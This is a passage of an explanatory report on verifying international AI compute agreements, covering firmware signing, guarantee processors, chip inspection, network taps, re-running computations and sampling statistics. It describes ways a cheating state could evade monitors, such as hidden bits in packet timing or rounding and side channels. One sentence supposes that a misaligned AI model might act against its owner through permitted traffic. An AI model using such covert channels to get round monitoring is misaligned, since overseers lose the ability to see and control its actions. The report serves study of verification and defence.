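One solution is to let a single signer extend the life of the current release. A signer could abuse this too, by publicly agreeing to stricter firmware while secretly extending the old version for a few of its own data centres. Attestation would expose those chips if the verifier could reach them, but the signing state might claim they were lost in transit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests keeping each signer's key in a device that numbers everything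 it signs and refuses to approve two conflicting versions, though the details still need research.

The most sensible compromise is probably to freeze only the first code that checks signatures and let several parties update the rest together. A small program is easier to review and perhaps to prove correct. But small frozen code isn't always safe. Researchers have found a flaw in the boot ROM of Apple's phones that no update can fix.

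### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Engineers have already published designs for the part of a chip that would do this checking. Google and several partners began OpenTitan, an open design for a separate security chip, in 2019. A British non-profit called lowRISC manages it, and Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company, began producing the chip in 2025, with Google's Chromebooks among the first intended uses. The logic design, firmware and tests are public, but the factory's component libraries and some of the physical layout are not. The company that puts an OpenTitan chip in a product chooses whose signatures the chip accepts, so a single vendor can still control which firmware runs on it.

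Caliptra is closer to what an accelerator needs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022 as a block of circuitry that chip companies can build into their processors. A second version, with signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, followed in 2025. Caliptra measures the first firmware that the processor loads and signs a report of the result. Caliptra's own circuits and firmware are open, but the rest of the processor's can stay closed. A GPU with Caliptra could therefore give trustworthy evidence of which GSP binary it had loaded, even if the binary's source code stayed secret.

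Caliptra's specification also lets the chip's owner add its own signature to the vendor's. This protects a cloud company from firmware that the vendor secretly adds, but it doesn't help a treaty verifier, who also needs protection from the owner.

A verifier would also have to confirm that the open block controls the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that the block might be a decoy, with the start-up decisions made elsewhere. Although NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, the company's attestation documentation in 2026 still requires certificates that lead back to NVIDIA's own root.

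### A second processor with public code

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would leave the accelerator's firmware closed and put an open chip, the guarantee processor, beside it. Petrie and colleagues proposed the idea in August 2024, and a three-part series commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency, developed it in 2025. The guarantee processor checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules and signs a certificate if the work complies. Both chips sit in an enclosure that shows signs of tampering or, in the stricter version, disables the accelerator when somebody breaks in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) separates this tamper response from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

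In the strongest design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. It can then treat the accelerator as a black box, up to a point, and need not trust the vendor's account of what the chip is doing. Changes to its own firmware would need signatures from several parties, as in the example above. Petrie and Aarne compare this with putting the same checks into the firmware of existing chips:

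| | New firmware on the accelerator | Separate guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|
| Whose help it needs | A component maker that can sign the firmware, usually the accelerator's vendor | Network-card makers or data-centre operators for a retrofit; the vendor for a built-in version |
| What outsiders can check | Little, because the chip around the firmware is proprietary | An open design, open code and samples of the finished chip |
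| View of the computing | Direct access to the chip's state | Data passing through, plus memory readings that an attacker might falsify |
| Physical security | Signals stay inside the chip, but secure boot may not withstand physical attack | Depends on the enclosure |
| Time | Fastest, apart from ordinary software | Two to four years if a retrofit goes smoothly |

For rivals, the main advantage of a separate processor is that neither has to trust the other's vendor. A version built into the accelerator would offer the best security, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with this design would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development.

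They recommend starting with the network card. It handles traffic between servers, and another manufacturer can supply a replacement. They budget $10 million to $100 million for a project in four parts: the enclosure, the processor, a reliable record of the accelerators' operations, and software that checks the record against the rules. Their estimates for the parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. According to Baker and colleagues, flexHEG research received only $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and funders expected to give another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware-enabled mechanisms of all kinds. A prototype using ordinary parts for under $5,000 a unit was under way in 2024, but its designers did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

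Opinions differ on how near the technology is. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. They also listed flexHEG among the mechanisms that need an early start. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful about the most ambitious forms. Intercepting traffic between individual chips would mean modifying extremely fast, proprietary connections, and nobody has yet solved the problem of confirming from such traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program. (The next section returns to these network taps.)

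The enclosure may be the weakest part. Petrie and Aarne counted only four products with the top rating for physical protection under the US government's FIPS 140 standard, and judged that a state could probably break even the best enclosures available. Those products protect small cryptographic processors. An enclosure for a modern accelerator must also release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and operators need a way to replace failed parts without giving an attacker an excuse to open it.

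Shared firmware also means shared flaws. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses a simple model of two rival states to show why this matters. The expected benefit of cheating first is:

`U × (1 − p) × w`

In this model, `U` is the value of winning an AI race, on a scale where keeping the agreement is worth 1, `p` is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and `w` is the chance that the first side to cheat wins. If `U` is 1.5 and `p` is 0.1, cheating has a higher expected value than keeping the agreement once `w` exceeds 0.74. If the other side notices quickly and responds, `w` should stay close to one half. But a firmware flaw might remove the limits on thousands of chips at once while the rival's chips stayed restricted, and that could raise `w` above 0.74. The inputs are guesses, and the threshold changes a lot with `U`, but under this model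 states might hesitate to bind their own chips with code that a rival could secretly defeat.

### Does the silicon match the design?

Even if both governments read the guarantee processor's design and firmware and find nothing wrong, they still have to trust that the factory made the chip they reviewed. Silicon has no practical equivalent of a reproducible build. A verifier could rerun the software that turns a written design into a physical layout, but Baker and colleagues note that it may not give the same result twice and that running it on a modern design can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. If the layouts did match, the verifier would still have to check the finished chip.

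Researchers have shown that a factory could make damaging changes to a chip that are very hard to notice. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described how to weaken a random-number generator based on an Intel design so that an attacker could guess its output, yet it still passed the usual tests. In 2016 a University of Michigan team manufactured a working processor with a malicious addition about the size of one logic gate that let an ordinary program take full control. Both teams worked with far simpler hardware than an accelerator, and neither found such a change in a commercial product. Publicly confirmed cases are scarce. The best-known allegation, Bloomberg's 2018 report of spy chips on Supermicro server boards, concerned added components rather than altered silicon, and the companies involved denied it.

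The most reliable check is to take chips apart layer by layer, photograph them under an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested this in 2023 on four chips of different generations, using the design files. They found 37 of 40 deliberate differences, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million basic circuit blocks. All three misses were on the newest chip, which used a 28-nanometre process. The H100 uses a process several generations newer and has much smaller features, with 80 billion transistors to check. This is a good reason to use a separate guarantee processor, which can be small and made with an older process.

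Taking a chip apart destroys it, so inspectors can only check a sample. If a fraction `f` of the chips is altered and the inspectors examine `n` of them, the chance that at least one altered chip is in the sample is:

`1 − (1 − f)^n`

Suppose a factory alters 10,000 out of a million chips, enough for a large secret training run. A random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. Inspection destroys the chips, so at $30,000 each the sample would cost $9 million. If the factory alters only ten chips, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent. Ten chips can't train a frontier model, though they might be enough to spy on a data centre. Detection also depends on the inspectors recognising an altered chip.

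Governments could also watch the manufacturing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes monitors in the factory, random assignment of chips to testing sites, and rewards for intelligence agencies that defeat the controls in authorised tests. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the checks on reprogrammable chips, whose regular structure makes unexpected changes easier to spot. They would also consider buying guarantee processors from three different manufacturers, giving all three the same instructions and following the majority. A single dishonest factory could not then approve a forbidden training run, though it might still be able to stop a permitted one, depending on how the accelerator handles disagreement among the processors.

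## Can AI computing be verified without trusting the chip's firmware?

With a guarantee processor, rival governments would not need to trust the accelerator's firmware, but both would have to trust the guarantee processor instead. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, thinks researchers should mostly give up on building a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, treats the accelerator as a box that might be doing anything. Each side uses its own machines to run checks on the cables that lead in and out of it.

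The draft assumes that the owner may be colluding with its government and every company in its country, including the chip's vendor, to break a treaty in secret. It also assumes that the verifier may be part of a similar alliance that wants to steal the owner's models.

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot in a Chinese data centre, and an American agency is the verifier. The accelerators sit in a pod of perhaps a few hundred, and only a monitored cable connects the pod to the outside world.

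1. The question enters the pod over the cable and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, picks up both as part of one stream of bytes, mixed with file transfers and administrators' commands.
2. The tap computes a hash of each group of network packets. It has fixed circuits, no software, and no means of interpreting the contents.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre. A glass splitter divides the light, so the owner sees exactly what the verifier sees. The owner computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
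4. The owner keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request.
5. Later, perhaps months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them back over a one-way link as a challenge.
6. The owner passes the matching traffic to an isolated room in its own building. The room holds at least three small clusters: one that the owner trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, reassembles the question and answer, runs the model again and judges whether the work was allowed.
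7. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree. If nothing is wrong, it can be as short as a list of the hashes they checked.

The verifier never receives the question, the answer or the model, even in encrypted form. The owner can't later substitute a more innocent conversation, because different traffic would have a different hash.

An owner that can't produce the traffic behind a hash fails the challenge outright. If the owner produces the traffic but the re-run gives a different answer, the owner may have lied about the work, or something may have broken. If the three clusters disagree with each other, nothing leaves the room and the parties investigate.

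None of these steps relies on what the accelerator reports about itself. Firmware could still hide a second model in the pod, but that model's results would be useless until they left the pod, and they would then appear as traffic that the declared work doesn't explain. The design doesn't protect against a hidden off-switch. If the vendor had planted one and used it, the taps would only record that the chips had stopped sending traffic.

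Re-running a large model takes powerful hardware, and the verifier may not have a powerful chip that it trusts. Cankaya proposes pairing an untrusted GPU with a small, simple computer that the verifier trusts. The trusted computer sends the GPU the inputs but not the answer the owner claims, so the GPU can't copy that answer and has to do the computation.

This stops simple forgery, but two GPUs with the same backdoor could still produce the same wrong answer. Baker and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that the owner convert its code to run on the verifier's own type of hardware. The verifier could also emulate the owner's chip in software, though an expert they interviewed estimated that this would cost around 10,000 times as much as running the chip itself.

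### How many checks are enough?

Suppose the verifier checks each workload with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others, and the owner breaks the rules 300 times. Each violation has a 99 per cent chance of escaping, so the chance of catching at least one is:

`1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%`

An owner who breaks the rules only 10 times has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding detection. Sampling therefore works much better against a large secret programme than against a few forbidden requests.

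The draft instead gives the number of workloads the verifier must check to detect a given share of forbidden work. The formula is the same as for inspecting a random sample of chips, so 300 checks are again enough to detect a share of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A share of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 checks. Neither number grows with the size of the data centre.

Both calculations assume that the taps capture everything and that the test always recognises a violation. If half of the owner's 300 violations in the earlier example bypass the taps, the chance of catching at least one falls from 95 to 78 per cent, and if all of them do, to zero. If the taps capture all 300 but the test recognises only one violation in ten, the chance is 26 per cent. The owner must also be unable to predict which workloads the verifier will pick. One commenter on the draft worried that the owner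 has too much influence over how the hashes map to workloads and might exploit it.

Cankaya has a second plan for the evaluation, which would replace the isolated room with zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof lets the owner show that a computation produced a given result without revealing the private data in it. The proofs are slow. A system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (the fragments of words that language models process). The draft applies this speed to an imaginary fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day:

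| GPUs making proofs | Share of the fleet | Proofs per day | A clean day rules out, with 95% confidence, a forbidden share above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | 110 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1,100 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 11,000 | 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 108,000 | 0.0028% |

Because the fleet is so large, even a small percentage represents many requests. With 100 GPUs making proofs, the owner could answer more than 4 million forbidden requests a day without exceeding the 0.028 per cent. If it answered only 1,000, the day's audit would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of including any of them. This level of detection may be tolerable for a rule about mass deployment, but it would be little use for a rule against designing a biological weapon, which might take only a few conversations.

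Current zero-knowledge systems also calculate with whole numbers, whereas accelerators use rounded decimals, so the proof may not match the chip's output exactly. Most of these proof systems require the owner to publish the model's architecture.

### What engineers have built

Nobody has reported a working prototype of the whole system. The most detailed published design for the tap is in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, 2026). The paper proposes tapping every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world, and having processors from both sides check each other's hashes. The aim is to make it infeasible to smuggle the results of undeclared work out through those wires.

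The device that records the network traffic also has to clean it. Packets contain values that nobody can reproduce afterwards, such as random numbers that a computer uses once and discards, and a cheating owner could hide a message in them. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* therefore proposes that the device erase anything an auditor couldn't check later, including patterns in packet timing.

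Cankaya's draft collects the partial results that exist for each component:

| Component | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Commercial products; Frankfurt's stock exchange operator has used 60 such devices | A tap in which each side's processors check the other's |
| Cleaning the traffic | A network switch that researchers at Rice University reprogrammed to remove hidden signals | A version in fixed circuits, without software |
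| Exact re-running | Cankaya's own emulator, which reproduced the arithmetic of a 4-billion-parameter model | Speed, and use inside a zero-knowledge proof |
| Withholding unchecked results | A prototype checker with only 3,543 lines of hardware code | A version that doesn't depend on one trusted checker |
| Judging what the work was | A demonstration in which Anthropic's Claude classified work as training or running a model | Evidence that it withstands deliberate deception |

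The last demonstration used readings of power, temperature, memory and how busy the chips were. A commenter on the draft wanted to begin with something similar, because cloud companies already collect such data and a result of "potentially training" could trigger an inspection. This would be cheap, but many of these readings come from the chip's own firmware and drivers, so a verifier who relied on them instead of a separate power meter would be trusting the vendor again.

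### When a re-run gives a different answer

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. If it then adds another 0.4, it gets 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model does billions of such additions for each token, and small rounding differences can eventually change a word in its output.

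As a result, an honest owner's work may fail the verifier's check. If the verifier tolerates small differences to avoid this, a dishonest owner can hide information in them.

Cankaya argues that a computation can be re-run exactly if the owner records the type of chip, the exact model weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processed together). Of these, only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. The owner would also have to avoid operations whose total depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

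One critic in the public discussion thought this was far too demanding, because every layer of software has to behave identically, including the mathematical libraries, the compiler and the code that moves data between chips. Much of that software is closed vendor code that the owner can't fix, and any new version could behave differently. The critic expected the burden to drive serious work, honest or not, onto hardware outside the scheme.

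Cankaya replied that widely used programs for running models already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek made its V4 code fully deterministic for its own reasons. Companies want determinism because it makes training more stable. With closed software, the verifier mainly needs to know the order of the additions, which reveals little about the rest of the vendor's code. The critic accepted this argument for running models but not for training them.

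That concession matters because many proposed treaties would limit training. Each training step depends on the one before, and the chips exchange far more data than a chatbot's questions and answers contain. To verify training, the draft would need either a perimeter around the whole training cluster or taps on the much faster links inside it, where passive splitting still needs testing. In the discussion, Cankaya suggested starting with verifying how models are run, and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

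*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a parallel design that does not require an exact match. The verifier re-runs a permitted computation and measures how well it predicts the tokens that actually came out. If the re-run gives a token a probability of `p`, that token can carry roughly `−log₂(p)` bits of unexplained information, which falls from 1 bit at 50 per cent to about 0.0145 bits at 99 per cent. A data centre that produced a million tokens a second, each with a 99 per cent probability, would leave room for about 14,500 hidden bits a second.

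For a ban on large training runs, Scher and Thiergart suggested a cruder method in 2024 that doesn't require re-running any computation. They would let about 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but allow only a slow connection to anything else. That connection could carry a chatbot's answers but not the updates that chips exchange during a large training run. They thought engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment. The limit would hold whatever firmware the chips ran, as long as nobody added another cable.

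### Guards, cables and hidden signals

The taps record only what passes through them, so the owner's obvious way to evade them is to send data by another route, such as radio, sound or the server's power supply. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections. It accepts that a few kilobits a second might still get out, because stopping all leaks would be much harder and more expensive.

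How much that tolerance matters depends on what the rule forbids. At 5 kilobits a second, an owner would need about 50 years to smuggle out a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters. But a token needs only about 17 bits, so the same channel could carry roughly 300 tokens of text a second, or 25 million a day. The channel would barely help someone spread a large training run over several sites, but it could be plenty for someone who wanted forbidden answers from a permitted model. Cankaya lists how much secret work such a channel would allow as an open question.

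In the isolated room, by contrast, even a few leaked bits could matter, because the machines handle the owner's model weights and customer data, and some of them belong to the verifier. The owner therefore converts every outgoing light signal to electricity and back, which removes anything hidden in the light. The owner can also randomise the signal's timing. The verifier has no reason to trust the owner's converter, so another splitter sends a copy of the converted signal back to the verifier's machine for comparison.

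People have to watch all this equipment. The draft calls for continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cables, everyone who enters, and what they touch. Inspectors would examine a random sample of the optical parts and sensors, and could take some to a laboratory. The draft suggests mixing guards and inspectors of different backgrounds so that they watch one another. A government that would not admit foreign inspectors to its data centres could not use the scheme.

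Cankaya defends the design by arguing that a treaty member wants to cheat secretly. Such a cheat has to stay hidden every time, while the verifier needs to succeed only once. The draft borrows a rule from cryptography, that cheating is deterred when:

`chance of being caught × cost of being caught > expected gain`

The argument is reasonable for a state that fears sanctions or the collapse of a treaty, but weaker for one that expects to gain a decisive lead before anybody can respond. A cheat can also test methods on its own copy of the equipment and use only those that work. One commenter pointed out that the draft considers only human cheats. A misaligned AI model might act against its honest owner through permitted traffic, and the threat of punishment might not deter it.

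### Does either side need to trust the other's chips?

For a data centre that both sides know about, the claim that nobody needs a mutually trusted chip mostly holds in theory. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the owner can watch every bit a tap sends and recompute it, so only the verifier needs to trust the tap's processor. The parts that both sides must trust are passive ones, such as glass splitters, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

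Each side still needs some chips that it trusts, and the draft treats any processor as untrusted unless the side relying on it made and assembled it at home. The United States and China can both make simple chips, but most countries can't, so a smaller state would have to rely on an ally. The receiver that turns light into bits looks simple but contains a complicated signal processor. Securing the supply chain for such a part takes years, even for one government's own use.

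The three clusters also have to differ from one another. If they share a flawed software library, an attacker might compromise all three in the same way, and the comparison would show perfect agreement. All three would also receive the same input, and the draft hasn't settled which device should produce it.

The largest gap in the scheme is that a government could run forbidden work in a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. A commenter objected that the scheme therefore needs mutually trusted tracking of chips. Cankaya agreed that this was important but left it out of the draft as mainly a political problem. Tracking could make the scheme depend on firmware again, since a regulator that locates chips by timing their signed replies relies on the vendor's keys and code. Physical inspections and factory records would avoid that dependence.

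### Faults and false alarms

A check can fail because the owner cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the checking software misjudged an unusual case, and the failure alone doesn't show which. If the verifier excuses every failure as a fault, the owner can cheat and blame the hardware or software. But treating every fault as cheating would lead to false accusations, and the treaty would soon collapse.

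Suppose the verifier runs 11,000 checks a day and one in a thousand gives a false alarm (an invented rate). That would be 11 false alarms a day, or about 4,000 a year. A real violation would be easy to miss among them, and an owner might keep its violations rare enough to blend in. Several commenters raised this objection, especially about "inspector agents", the AI programs that would judge what a piece of work was for.

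The objection is much stronger for some rules than for others. The inspector can check whether the owner used an approved model by matching files, so false alarms should be rare. Deciding whether a conversation helped someone plan a fraud requires judgement, and the inspector will often be wrong. The draft notes this difference and calls for tests that reveal the typical faults before deployment. It also calls for an agreed series of steps from a first query to a full investigation, but leaves those steps to later work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand a pause at the cluster concerned, and finally impose partial penalties.

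Investigations also reduce the owner's secrecy. A malicious machine in the isolated room could leak one bit of information by failing on purpose, so the two sides would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

### Six layers of evidence

Taps are only one of six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe. They expect each layer, once complete, to be able to verify compliance on its own. Only the first requires the accelerator to give honest evidence about itself:

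| Layer | Does it depend on the accelerator's firmware? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Yes, for secure boot and honest records | Untrusted suppliers; flawed chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Not to record traffic; perhaps to re-run work on the same type of chip | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters, plus re-running | Not for the readings; perhaps for the re-runs | Imprecise |
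| Whistleblower programmes | No | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | No | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | No | Hard for other countries to check |

Baker and colleagues expect the on-chip layer to have the smallest margin of error, if engineers can ever make it secure, because code on the chip can monitor the chip's work directly. They consider the off-chip layers best suited to a period when a small amount of undeclared computing would do little harm. That period may end as AI needs less computing to reach a given ability.

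The layers can also interfere with each other. Confidential computing on recent GPUs encrypts the traffic between chips, so a tap that has to read that traffic is useless unless the owner shares the key. It may be better to record the encrypted traffic and leave the owner to explain it, as the design that bounds unexplained information does.

The second and third layers are less independent than they look, because both may rely on re-running work on machines that somebody has to trust. The last three layers need little new technology, and Baker and colleagues think these layers could provide some assurance soon. Determined states could probably get around the first three until research makes substantial progress.

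### Cost and time

Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, those limits are $30 million and $3 million. MIRI estimates that the parts for blocking hidden signals would cost less than 1 per cent, but that estimate comes from three weeks of research and excludes guards, inspectors and the isolated room. The cost of the taps depends on how much traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre, which the draft lists as an open question.

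The draft also sets a goal of equipment that governments could install within weeks or months. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more cautious in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the same Oxford initiative. They judge that countries can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their plan needs purpose-built monitors in data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where private computations could run. Scher and Thiergart had called such mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Cankaya's three clusters are meant to avoid the need for it, though they require a guarded room in every building or a secure way to bring data to a shared room.

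The Oxford report bases its conclusion on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: companies can train large models across many small data centres with little loss, better algorithms quickly reduce the computing needed, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty has to cover that work too. Cankaya expects giant clusters to make training across several sites unnecessary, and so treats it as an unusual case. That may be right for companies that train openly. But the Oxford assumption is safer to plan for, because under a treaty that banned large training runs, a cheat would have a strong reason to spread the work over many small sites.
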